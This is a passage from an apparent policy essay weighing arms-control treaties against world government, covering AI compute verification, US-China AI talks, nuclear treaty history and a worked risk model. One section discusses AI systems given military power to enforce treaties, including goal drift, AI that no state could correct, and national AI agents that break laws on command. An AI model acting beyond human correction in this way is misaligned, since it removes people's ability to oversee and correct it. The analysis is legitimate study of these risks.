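Baker and colleagues make the more general point that a model can comply with a technical rule and still be dangerous. This might be true even if inspectors confirmed beyond doubt that a country trained the model with fewer than the permitted number of operations. Testing what a model can do would measure the danger more directly, but testers can only test a model that already exists, and they may not discover everything it can do. A workable agreement would probably use compute to decide which projects to examine and tests to decide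 which may continue.

### Civilian and military uses

Most technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states have managed to limit some of it. In *Dual Use Deception*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) argue that whether states can limit a technology depends on two features. One is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. If the two look alike, inspectors need to get very close to find a violation. The other is how widely the technology is spread through a country's armed forces and economy. If it is widespread, inspectors who get close will also learn many things unrelated to the agreement.

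Limits on a technology with only one of these problems may still be verifiable. If its civilian and military versions look different, inspectors can watch from a distance even if the technology is widely used. If the versions look alike but the technology is confined to a few sites, inspectors can examine those sites without seeing much else. Vaynman and Volpe find that agreements are least likely when a technology has both problems, because the trade-off between transparency and security is then most severe.

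AI seems to have both. One model can help a bank fix its software and help an army break into a network, and the same data centre may serve both on the same day. To check the Shenzhen pledge to keep humans involved in major military decisions, for example, Chinese officers would have to watch decisions inside American command centres, which no American government would allow. Even if one did, a software update could remove the human role a week after the officers left.

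A limit on large training runs avoids some of this, because it applies whatever the system is for. Inspectors need only find the run, as inspectors under the 1946 atomic plan would have needed only to find a mine. They may also be able to find it without learning much else. amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* recommends that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims for outsiders to check and withhold everything else, including model weights and customer data. The INF treaty's missile scanner worked on the same principle.

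If engineers could make such equipment reliable, limits on AI would be easier to verify than Vaynman and Volpe's argument suggests. Armies would probably be the last to accept it in their data centres, because they would have to trust equipment that a rival had helped to design. But if an agreement exempted military data centres, the most dangerous projects could be carried out there.

### Where the US-China talks stand

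The United States and China are still a long way from inspecting each other's data centres. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). When Trump and Xi agreed on the November session and the incident channel later that month, it was not clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each government would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.)

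US and Chinese negotiators were short of time in September and left the details for their November talks on AI, according to Yuyuan Tantian's Chinese commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It suggested that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control over a model, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that fails to report one. It also proposed that more countries take part.

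Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the two governments would use the dialogue to share methods of testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a small step towards verification, because two governments cannot check a rule about dangerous abilities until they measure those abilities in the same way. But an incident channel carries only what each government chooses to send, so it would do little to expose a secret project, though it would help with an accident that both wanted to contain.

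It is unclear whether the November session took place. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting on 19 November, reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety but mentions no separate session. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the talks should cover next, still described the session as due that month. Trump and Xi are to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

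They also disagree about how far rules should go. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects at least a year or two of work to produce a loose set of arrangements between experts, diplomats and security officials rather than a single arms control treaty. It adds that Beijing has many agencies interested in AI but none with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced systems, so American inspectors might have no obvious counterpart.

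In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP has since recommended that Washington use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Much of the work on tamper-proof chips and trusted computers could start before any treaty exists. Starting early would give the countries more options in a crisis.

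American export controls could both help and hinder a treaty limiting AI. Scher and Thiergart point out that the controls keep advanced chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that would have to consent to a treaty. But the controls also give China a reason to build a chip industry that outsiders cannot easily monitor. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they may still buy because they were trying to develop their own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use chips could replace some of the blanket bans. That would benefit American chipmakers and give China something in return for accepting inspection.

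### Which problems unification would remove

A world government would avoid most of the problems caused by distrust between states. It could supervise every advanced chip factory itself. Its inspectors could repeat a company's work on their own computer, so it would not have to build one that two hostile powers both trusted.

A world government would also usually face weaker opponents than treaty inspectors would. Scher and Thiergart judge their methods against well-funded states, which can corrupt a supplier, threaten a whistleblower's family and keep a secret for years. Few companies could do all that. Sensors and taps that a great power could defeat too easily might therefore be good enough for a world government, at least until a region with the resources of a former great power decided to resist.

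A world government would face much the same technical difficulties as a treaty. AI development would keep getting more efficient unless the government also restricted research. A fixed limit would weaken as fast as it would under a treaty, although a world regulator could lower it without waiting for the United States and China to agree. Inspectors would still have trouble telling which research was dangerous and whether their tests had found everything a model could do.

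California shows on a small scale how a government can regulate AI companies over which it has legal authority. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the state's frontier AI law leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, because they hold much of the expertise. Government bodies then check what the companies say. The law requires no treaty and exposes no military secrets to a rival, but officials still have to find people who understand the systems well enough to question the developers, and a world regulator would recruit from the same small group of experts.

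A world government would make the equipment used to verify limits on AI easier to abuse. Equipment that reports what a chip is doing can often also switch the chip off, and whoever controls it could cut off a newspaper or an opposition party that depended on AI. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown. Rival states would have good reason to insist on this rule and to watch how the others used the equipment, but under a world government all the parties might answer to the same leader.

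A world government's power to search anywhere would matter more each year as dangerous AI systems came to need fewer chips. While such systems need tens of thousands of chips, treaty inspectors with access to declared sites and electricity records have a good chance of finding them. If sixteen chips were ever enough, even inspectors who could search anywhere might miss them. Unless it watched nearly everyone, a world government would then depend on somebody reporting the project, as a treaty body would.

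## What happens when a state cheats or withdraws

Catching a cheat protects the other members of a treaty only if they respond. In the repeated games described earlier, they respond by ending their own cooperation. Real governments can also protest, impose sanctions or use force. Each of these responses has drawbacks for the governments that use it.

### Choosing a response

The easiest response to a violation is to protest. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 did not allow one. The Soviet Union denied for years that the radar broke the treaty, then admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. Protest achieved much less when Russia developed a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. American officials raised the missile with senior Russians more than 30 times from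 2013 onwards, according to New Paradigms Forum's *The Politics of Arms Control*, and also took the matter to the treaty's commission for such disputes. Russia kept the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

Sanctions can punish a state for breaking a treaty without ending the treaty. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) gives the example of Iran and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which all but five members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The UN Security Council sanctioned Iran for breaking its obligations, but no member left the treaty, and Iran could end the sanctions by complying.

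The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran added a "snapback" clause. If one of the major parties complained, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto could bring the sanctions back but could not block them. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. But Russia and China refused to recognise them, and no clause could force them to stop trading with Iran.

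States traditionally punish a violation by matching it, usually after a formal withdrawal. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets members suspend or end a treaty after a serious breach, but *Strong States’ Noncompliance, Absence, and Self-Interest*, a law journal article, considers this very unlikely. Matching destroys the agreement, and for some weapons it makes no sense. When Syria's government used chemical weapons after joining the convention that bans them, nobody would have been safer if other members had used them too. Egel and Vaynman note that Syria's violations were not followed by many others.

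Force has mostly delayed nuclear programmes. Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, which set back Iran's programme but made the rest of it harder to monitor. Although Iran stayed in the NPT, it suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

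These responses have worked worst against the strongest states. Perkovich observes in *No Losers* that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements and the United States to walk out of them. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the Iran agreement in 2018, although Russia and Iran were complying at the time, and it suffered little for either departure. Perkovich adds that a state becomes interested in cheating or leaving when the military balance has moved against it since it signed. Members might then do better to adjust the terms than to punish that state, provided they can agree on what has changed.

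States with opposite ambitions can still reach useful arms agreements, even after one has cheated, because both may want to avoid a war or save money. The Soviet Union was already violating two arms agreements when it negotiated the INF Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles. Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, disagrees. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* takes repeated cheating as proof that such agreements are hopeless. It argues that the United States shares no aim with Russia and China that a treaty could serve, because the United States wants stability while they want to overturn the existing order.

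The violations that arms control survived were also fairly small. A misplaced radar or one extra type of missile would not have decided who won a war, so the United States could safely spend years complaining. It could not have safely done the same about a weapon that would give the cheater a permanent victory.

### North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In March 1993, after inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared, it gave the three months' notice required to leave. It suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice ran out. The following year, the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, but expected that to start a war that could kill hundreds of thousands of people in South Korea. Instead, it made a deal under which North Korea froze its plutonium production.

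That deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period ten years earlier.

The inspectors' agency reported the case to the Security Council in February. The Council expressed concern but imposed no penalty, partly because China opposed sanctions. It acted forcefully only after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. North Korea has tested five more bombs since, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that it had about 50 warheads at the start of 2025. In 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

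Inspectors caught the discrepancy a decade before North Korea withdrew from the treaty and 14 years before its first nuclear test. The other members still failed to enforce the treaty against one of the world's poorest countries, because it had artillery within range of Seoul and a powerful neighbour that did not want it to collapse. A world government would not have faced a Chinese or Russian veto and could have cut off all trade. But the artillery would also have deterred a world army, at least until the army found a way to destroy it quickly.

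The NPT survived North Korea's exit. Egel and Vaynman point out that no rush to build nuclear weapons followed. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, more than 190 countries had signed the treaty by 2021, and North Korea was still the only one to have left. Japan and South Korea, the neighbours with most to fear, could have built bombs fairly quickly. But the United States has promised to protect both, so their alliances with it may explain their restraint as much as the treaty does.

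### New START runs out

A treaty can also end without anyone cheating or leaving. New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. It allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Inspections had already stopped when Russia suspended data exchanges in February 2023, but Russia said it would stay within the limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. When it expired on 5 February 2026, Donald Trump said he would rather negotiate a new and better treaty than extend the old one.

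The expiry left the world's two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in decades. New missiles take years to build, but each side could load spare warheads onto missiles it already has, in some cases within months. The treaty had counted only deployed warheads, and Perkovich estimates that each side has about 4,000 strategic warheads altogether. Without inspectors, each also has more reason to suspect that the other is loading its spares.

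China makes New START harder to replace. Just Security's *Arms Control After New START* says that Beijing has consistently refused serious talks on nuclear arms while expanding its arsenal. It argues that the United States may have to build up first to bring China to the table, much as NATO's missile deployments in the 1980s helped produce the INF Treaty. That build-up could also start a three-way arms race. Perkovich expects an American expansion aimed at China to provoke Russia as well.

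Expiry dates make it easier for governments to sign treaties. When the United States and Russia signed New START in 2010, neither could know how many warheads China would have sixteen years later, so a temporary limit was safer to accept than a permanent one. The NPT started with a 25-year term, and its members made it permanent in 1995, after they had seen how it worked. A world government would have no expiry date, so its founders would have to accept that uncertainty from the start.

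### Would disarmed powers race to rearm?

Suppose instead that every country gives up nuclear weapons under a treaty. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, asks why anyone should expect this to be safer than a world with some of them. He complains that advocates of abolition had not examined what would happen in a major war, a problem Russell had raised in 1947. No country had nuclear weapons when war began in 1939, but the United States developed and used them before it ended.

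Schelling thinks of "having the bomb" as a schedule of how many weapons a government could build and how soon. The United States took about five years to make its first two. India, which has already built bombs, might need a few weeks to build more if it kept its people and supplies ready. Schelling also doubts that inspectors could find every stock of bomb material, and thinks only a whistleblower would be likely to expose a hidden one. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator, or could sit at the bottom of a well, where water would hide its radiation.

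He reasons from this that responsible governments would keep such material within reach in case others did, and would start building when war looked likely. The first government to finish could bomb its rivals' workshops, threaten to bomb them unless the rivals let in teams to dismantle everything, or strike at the enemy's leaders and demand surrender. It could honestly call any of these self-defence.

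Schelling therefore expects a dozen or so countries to keep rearmament plans on high alert, with drills and target lists. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", he writes. He sees one possible way out, an emergency "rearmament agreement", in which all sides would build small deterrent forces, monitored by the same inspectors who had been verifying their disarmament.

Bollfrass (2009), then at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, replied that December in *Freezer Burn, Part II*. Bollfrass argues that a few bombs are worth much less than Schelling supposes, because they are good at destroying cities and destroying cities does not win wars. In the American Civil War, the Union burned Atlanta and took the southern capital, but the war ended only when the Union had surrounded the southern armies. Bollfrass also thinks that only the United States and Russia could plausibly hide enough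 material to matter. Countries that had agreed to disarm would have arranged a swift conventional response to any violation, and each would weigh the consequences before rearming.

The reply is right that preparing to rearm is different from rearming. But Bollfrass assumes good relations and strong enforcement, and a treaty with both would be in little danger anyway. Schelling worries about a time when relations have turned bad and the members disagree about whom to punish. A few bombs may also deter an army they cannot defeat, as North Korea's probably have.

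Schelling's comparison of a disarmed world with a nuclear-armed one is also out of date in another way. He wrote that the existing nuclear powers showed no sign of an arms race and should not trade away this "nuclear quiet". China is now expanding its arsenal and New START is gone, so a disarmed world would only have to be less tense than an armed world considerably worse than the one he described.

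### What longer rebuilding times change

The danger Schelling describes depends on how quickly countries can rebuild. Suppose two former nuclear powers need the same amount of time to make usable weapons, and the second notices and starts D months after the first. The first then has a monopoly for D months, and slower rebuilding by both countries does not by itself shorten it.

If rebuilding a bomb takes T months and detecting the work takes D months, the second country has T − D months between noticing and the first bomb. If T is 2 and D is 1, it has one month, and will probably spend it building its own. If T is 24 and D is 3, it has 21 months to negotiate, organise sanctions or attack the workshops with ordinary weapons. With a rebuilding time that long, a short crisis would also end long before either side could benefit from rearming. The most dangerous part of the Cuban missile crisis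 lasted thirteen days. A war lasting years would still leave time for a race, so longer rebuilding times are mainly a reason to reject the claim that every crisis would be nuclear.

Countries could lengthen T by diluting their bomb uranium, mixing plutonium into waste that is hard to process, and closing their weapons plants. Skills would fade as well. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that much of what weapon designers know is unwritten practice and judgement, so a generation without designers might have to reinvent part of the craft. This has happened on a small scale. When the United States began refurbishing one type of warhead in the 2000s, it found that it no longer knew how to make a secret material called Fogbank. Few records survived and most of the staff had retired, and relearning the process delayed the work by at least a year.

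A state with hidden plutonium or enriched uranium could build bombs much sooner, because producing the material is usually the slowest step. Even an honest government could not prove that it had no hidden stock. American records show about 2.4 tonnes more plutonium than the country's stores contain, probably because of decades of measurement errors and losses in waste. That is equivalent to nearly 500 bombs at 5 kilograms each. Inspectors in a disarmed world would have to accept uncertainties of this size in at least two countries.

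### Would a world state forget how?

Unification would not remove the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons either. A world state would still have nuclear power stations, physicists and machine tools, and it would probably keep some weapons experts of its own in case a region began to rearm. The central government would hold the plans for rearmament that national governments had held before.

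That would help in peacetime. A regional government would have no lawful weapons ministry, and if it expected no war with its neighbours, it would have little reason to risk hiding plutonium. Over several generations, the skills to build weapons might survive only in a few central laboratories. But Schelling's reasoning about responsible governments also applies to a region that thinks the union may break up. It would have to consider what other regions would do in the first weeks of a civil war, and whether one of them already had those laboratories.

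The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 suggests how nuclear capability might be divided if a world state broke up. Ukraine was left with about 1,900 long-range warheads and a missile factory, but Russia had the main weapons laboratories and control of the launch codes. Ukraine gave up the warheads by 1996 in exchange for money, reactor fuel and promises about its borders. If the two had gone to war as the union broke up, the codes and laboratories would have given Russia a major advantage. A world state would also have to choose between spreading out its nuclear expertise, which would give many regions a quick route to the bomb, and concentrating it, which would give one region a head start.

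With AI there is even less to rebuild. Anyone who had hidden a copy of a banned model and enough chips to run it could be using it again within hours. Making rebuilding take longer is therefore a realistic aim for nuclear weapons but a poor one for AI systems that already exist. This is a strong reason to reach an agreement before anyone trains dangerous ones.

### What the statistics say about treaties

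Individual cases can support almost any view of treaties, so several researchers have looked for patterns across many of them. In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published a review of 224 studies of treaties' effects, pooling the results of the 82 that gave enough detail. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary of the review for governments, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few seemed to do harm.

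Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial penalties or expulsion, were the only design feature that seemed to improve a treaty's chances of success. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Taken at face value, this suggests that a treaty with penalties, like the trade bans in the Montreal Protocol, is more likely to work than one that relies on inspection.

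The counts behind the finding, which come from Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, make it much weaker as evidence about weapons.

| Field | Treaties evaluated | With an enforcement mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 |

Only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had enforcement mechanisms, and both were environmental. The review therefore does not show whether penalties would make a security treaty work, because none of the security treaties it covered had them. Security treaties are also only some of the 28 in the last row. The review left out SALT, the INF Treaty and New START, the best-known limits on major weapons, because it covered only treaties among more than two countries.

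Poirier told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work?*, that trade treaties succeeded with or without enforcement, and that agreements among about five countries or fewer seemed to do better than those with hundreds. Both findings fit the idea that treaties work when members want what the others are offering and can see whether they deliver it. That is somewhat encouraging for a pact between the United States and China. But such studies measure outcomes that occur every year, like trade flows or child labour. If a treaty halved a 1 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophic war, decades of data might not reveal the effect.

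The effect of a treaty is also hard to judge because countries choose which treaties to join. Imagine a ban on nuclear weapons that changes no country's behaviour. Of 100 countries, 90 do not want nuclear weapons, and all of them join. Of the ten that do want them, five join and five stay out, and two in each group start a weapons programme. The ban would look extremely effective, because only 2 of its 95 members (about 2 per cent) started a programme, compared with 2 of the 5 non-members (40 per cent).

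The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study of the NPT. They estimated each government's preferences from the other treaties it had joined, then compared NPT members with non-members that had similar preferences and circumstances. Countries that had ratified the treaty were still considerably less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that Fuhrmann and Lupu also summarised 13 quantitative studies of the question, which had reached varied results. CSIS doubts that any statistical method can settle the question. Countries with very different intentions all join the NPT, and no one can be certain what each country intends, so CSIS argues that the treaty's own effect is impossible to separate from everything else. South Korea, for example, ratified the treaty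 in 1975, while the United States was pressing it to abandon a secret weapons programme. It later gave up the programme, and either the treaty or the pressure could have been the reason.

Fuhrmann and Lupu's study is still the more relevant of the two to strong treaties, because it concerns a weapon that can destroy countries and tries to account for self-selection. It suggests that a security treaty can work without automatic penalties of its own when most members would rather go without a weapon as long as their neighbours do too. It is weaker evidence about a government that has already decided to build the weapon, and the NPT did not stop North Korea from doing so.

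### Letting AI enforce the agreement

Treaties are usually hard to enforce because whoever promises to enforce them may change their mind, but AI systems might not. The gunslingers in Fearon's example would not need to shoot if each could commit not to. According to the post *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, rivals that could make binding commitments would also waste less on arms and monitoring.

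*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes how AI might provide such a commitment. Countries with different values would agree on a compromise and jointly design AI systems to uphold it. They would then give those systems enough power, including military power, to enforce it. *AGI and Lock-in* lists a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction among the goals such an institution could pursue.

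States can disagree about how a written treaty applies to cases its drafters never imagined. A stored AI system could interpret the agreement instead. If a new weapon appeared, the institution could run an unaltered copy of the original system, give it the relevant facts and ask whether the ban applied. To guard against copies whose goals had gradually drifted, it could reset them often, have them check one another, or take a majority vote among many of them. Digital error correction and backups in many places would keep the original from degrading.

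The systems could also do the work that now needs human soldiers, inspectors and engineers. A reliably loyal AI force would avoid the problem that critics of a world army feared, that soldiers might refuse to fight their own countries. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its aims for millions of years.

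All of this requires AI systems that reliably have the goals their designers intended, and nobody yet knows how to build them, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge. They are more confident that the institution could preserve information and defend itself than that its systems would have the right goals and keep them. If the designers got the goals slightly wrong, the systems would control an army and no state could correct them.

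States would also have to trust that the shared system had not been secretly designed to favor one of them. They could probably inspect it more openly than one another's bases, because a system built for the purpose need not contain anyone's military secrets. But if a country with better AI researchers could hide something that its partners would miss, the partners would be wise to refuse. The handover would also be dangerous, because members could still back out until the enforcer was strong enough to defeat any of them, and the weeks just before that would be their last chance to do so.

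National AI systems could weaken the arrangement too. *Law-Following AI 3* describes a hypothetical agreement between the two leading countries not to race towards AGI and to share the economic gains. If each country has AI agents that will break the law when told to, neither can be confident that the other is keeping the agreement.

A weaker version would be safer to try first. An AI system that controlled no weapons could judge whether a violation had occurred and release money that members had deposited in advance. This would remove some of the delay and political bargaining that followed North Korea's exit. A great power could still afford to lose its deposit, so the system would not resolve the hardest cases.

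### A treaty with no exit

In the full version, where the enforcer can defeat any member, a state gains nothing by cheating and cannot leave. The members would not need rearmament plans, because the enforcer would stop a secret programme and any war that might start a race. This arrangement, which the members could still call a treaty, would provide the safety from rivalry that advocates of world government want.

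The states would also have given up sovereignty over major force. Even if the enforcer ruled only on weapons at first, nothing but its own goals would stop it from ruling on other matters. Like a world government, it would be a single point of failure.

The lack of an exit would also preserve the treaty's mistakes. The NPT lets the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them, and an incorruptible enforcer built in 1968 to uphold its text would still be protecting that privilege. A permanent ban on superintelligence could save humanity from a disaster but, if researchers later learned to build it safely, deny people its benefits forever. Under an ordinary treaty, members that find such a mistake can renegotiate or leave, and the threat of leaving makes the others willing to renegotiate.

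Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a good institution might resist all but a few kinds of change that people endorse, such as change through democratic votes or further moral reflection. That would help, but a powerful group could use any procedure for changing the rules to loosen them. If two-thirds of the members could lift a weapons ban immediately, a coalition of that size could do so and legally start building the weapons. The founders could require a larger majority, or a delay long enough for the outvoted members to prepare. Either safeguard would also make it harder to change the ban for good reasons.

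The enforcer does not have to be permanent. Its founders could set it up for twenty years and renew it only if they were satisfied, as the NPT's members did in 1995. But as the end of the term approached, a member that expected the others not to renew would have a reason to prepare to rearm. A fixed term would therefore bring back some of the fear that the enforcer was supposed to end. *AGI and Lock-in* also mentions Toby Ord's principle that the only thing to lock in is the minimisation of lock-in. An enforcer that followed this principle might have permanent orders to prevent weapons that could end civilization and to stop anyone, including itself, from seizing permanent power, with everything else left for later generations to decide.

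## A worked estimate of the remaining gain

Nobody has measured how much treaties or a world government would reduce the risk from rivalry, so the inputs below are illustrative guesses. A simple model can still show how they combine and which matter most.

| Input | Value | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 1% a year | Rivalry-driven risk under the present order |
| c | 90% | The part of that risk that treaties cover; the rest comes from holdouts and from technologies that no treaty mentions |
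| e | 80% | How much of the covered risk the treaties remove, after allowing for cheating, weak responses and withdrawals |
| b | 0.1 points a year | Extra risk from a breakout against members that have disarmed |
| i | 15% | The part of the original risk that survives unification as internal conflict |
| a | 0.05 points a year | New dangers of unification other than tyranny, such as misuse of the world army's weapons |

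Treaties then leave a yearly risk of

RT = R0(1 − ce) + b = 1 × (1 − 0.72) + 0.1 = 0.38 per cent

and unification leaves

RU = iR0 + a = 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 per cent

Strong treaties remove 0.62 points of risk a year and world government removes 0.80, so treaties achieve 78 per cent of the reduction that world government would. Moving from treaties to world government would remove a further 0.18 points a year.

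With these inputs, treaties would match unification only if they removed all of the risk they covered. The gain from unification would also disappear if it left 33 per cent of the original risk as internal conflict instead of 15 per cent. No country has ever contained several former great powers, so 33 per cent cannot be ruled out.

### From one year to a century

If the yearly risk stays at r, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

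| Period | Present order | Treaties | Unification | Marginal gain | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0% | 0.38% | 0.20% | 0.18 points | 78% |
| 10 years | 9.6% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 1.8 points | 77% |
| 100 years | 63.4% | 31.7% | 18.1% | 13.5 points | 70% |
| 500 years | 99.3% | 85.1% | 63.2% | 21.9 points | 39% |

The gap grows because the risk recurs every year. At 0.38 per cent a year, the average wait for a catastrophe is about 260 years, and at 0.20 per cent it is 500. But the gap after a century is less than 18 percentage points (100 × 0.18), because the model counts only the first catastrophe.

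The share captured falls because a given cut in yearly risk lowers the century's total risk by more when the remaining yearly risk is low. Someone who gives up one of two deadly habits may soon die of the other, so giving up the second often saves more years. Treaties cut yearly risk by 0.62 points, which lowers the total by 31.7 points, or about 51 for each yearly point. Unification cuts yearly risk by a further 0.18 points, which lowers the total by another 13.5 points, or about 75 for each yearly point.

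These figures assume that both orders last. If the treaties instead lapse after 50 years and the yearly risk returns to 1 per cent, the risk over the century is 50 per cent, and the share of the gain that treaties capture drops to 30 per cent. If the world government also breaks up after 50 years, that share is 74 per cent. The advantage of world government therefore depends heavily on whether it would outlast treaties, as Hobbes and Hamilton claimed a single authority would.

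### How much tyranny or upheaval would cancel the gain

The 0.20 per cent for unification leaves out the risk of tyranny. A tyranny risk of 0.18 points a year would cancel the gain, if a permanent world tyranny and the catastrophes in the model are all as bad as extinction. Caplan's figure for a united world, 25 per cent over a thousand years, comes to about 0.03 points a year, a sixth of that threshold. Somin's illustrative 1 per cent is more than five times the threshold, though it includes dictatorships that might end.

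Achieving unification could also be dangerous. Let T be the one-time risk of a catastrophe on the way. Over a century, the two orders are equally safe when

(1 − T) × 0.998¹⁰⁰ = 0.9962¹⁰⁰

which makes T about 16.5 per cent. This is more than the 13.5 points that unification gains, because some of the worlds ruined by the transition would have been ruined later anyway. A world government that lasted only 50 years would justify a transition risk of only 8.6 per cent. The two dangers also use up the same margin, so if tyranny added 0.09 points a year, the acceptable transition risk over a century would again be 8.6 per cent.

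The assumption that every catastrophe is as bad as extinction favours unification. A war that killed ten million people would be horrifying, but humanity would recover, as it did from the Second World War. If only one in ten of the model's catastrophes did permanent damage, and the rest were negligible by comparison, the limit on tyranny would fall to 0.018 points a year, and Caplan's figure would exceed it. People who care mainly about the very long run should therefore worry more about world tyranny than the first calculation suggests, unless they think most of the risk from rivalry is of extinction.

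### What forecasters have estimated

There are published estimates for a few nuclear agreements. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent, or roughly 0.25 and 0.05 per cent a year over about twenty years.

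The survey then asked how much various measures would reduce the risk. The median expert expected a 10 per cent cut from bringing the treaty against nuclear tests into force and a 9 per cent cut from a treaty to stop making bomb material. About two in five experts expected no effect from either. The experts expected more from a secure communications network for crises (25 per cent) and from reviews by each nuclear power of how to prevent accidental or mistaken launches (20 per cent), neither of which would require any country to give up a weapon.

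The median expert in the survey estimated that all six measures together would halve the risk. The middle half of the experts estimated a reduction of between 31 and 80 per cent. If the median is right, these modest measures would achieve at least half as much as a world government could, even one that removed the risk entirely. A strong treaty regime should do better, but the survey did not cover one. The median expert gave governments only a 5 to 7 per cent chance of adopting the two treaties among the six measures.

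Such forecasts can be badly wrong. In a 2005 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, the median estimate among 79 security specialists was a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but that does little to refute the estimate, since an event with a 20 per cent chance usually doesn't happen.

The estimates also suggest that 1 per cent a year is too high for nuclear war alone. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of a new war between great powers at about one in three over roughly 30 years, or 1.3 per cent a year, but estimates that such a war would probably cause fewer than a million casualties. If every yearly risk in the model were a quarter as large, treaties would still capture 78 per cent of unification's yearly safety gain. The limit on tyranny would fall to 0.045 points a year and the limit on transition risk to about 4.4 per cent.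 The size of the danger therefore matters little to how well treaties compare with unification, but it matters a great deal to whether unification is worth its own risks.

For AI, the nearest thing to an estimate comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this agreement Plan A and recommends it, but does not predict it. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said that people would more likely than not lose control of AI if the present race continued. He put the chance of total catastrophe with Plan A at roughly 15 per cent.

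If the risk is 50 per cent with a race and 15 per cent with the agreement, the agreement removes 35 percentage points. Even if a world government removed the other 15, the agreement would account for 70 per cent of the total reduction. That is close to the model's result, but it rests on one person's judgement of a plan he helped to write. He also gave Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

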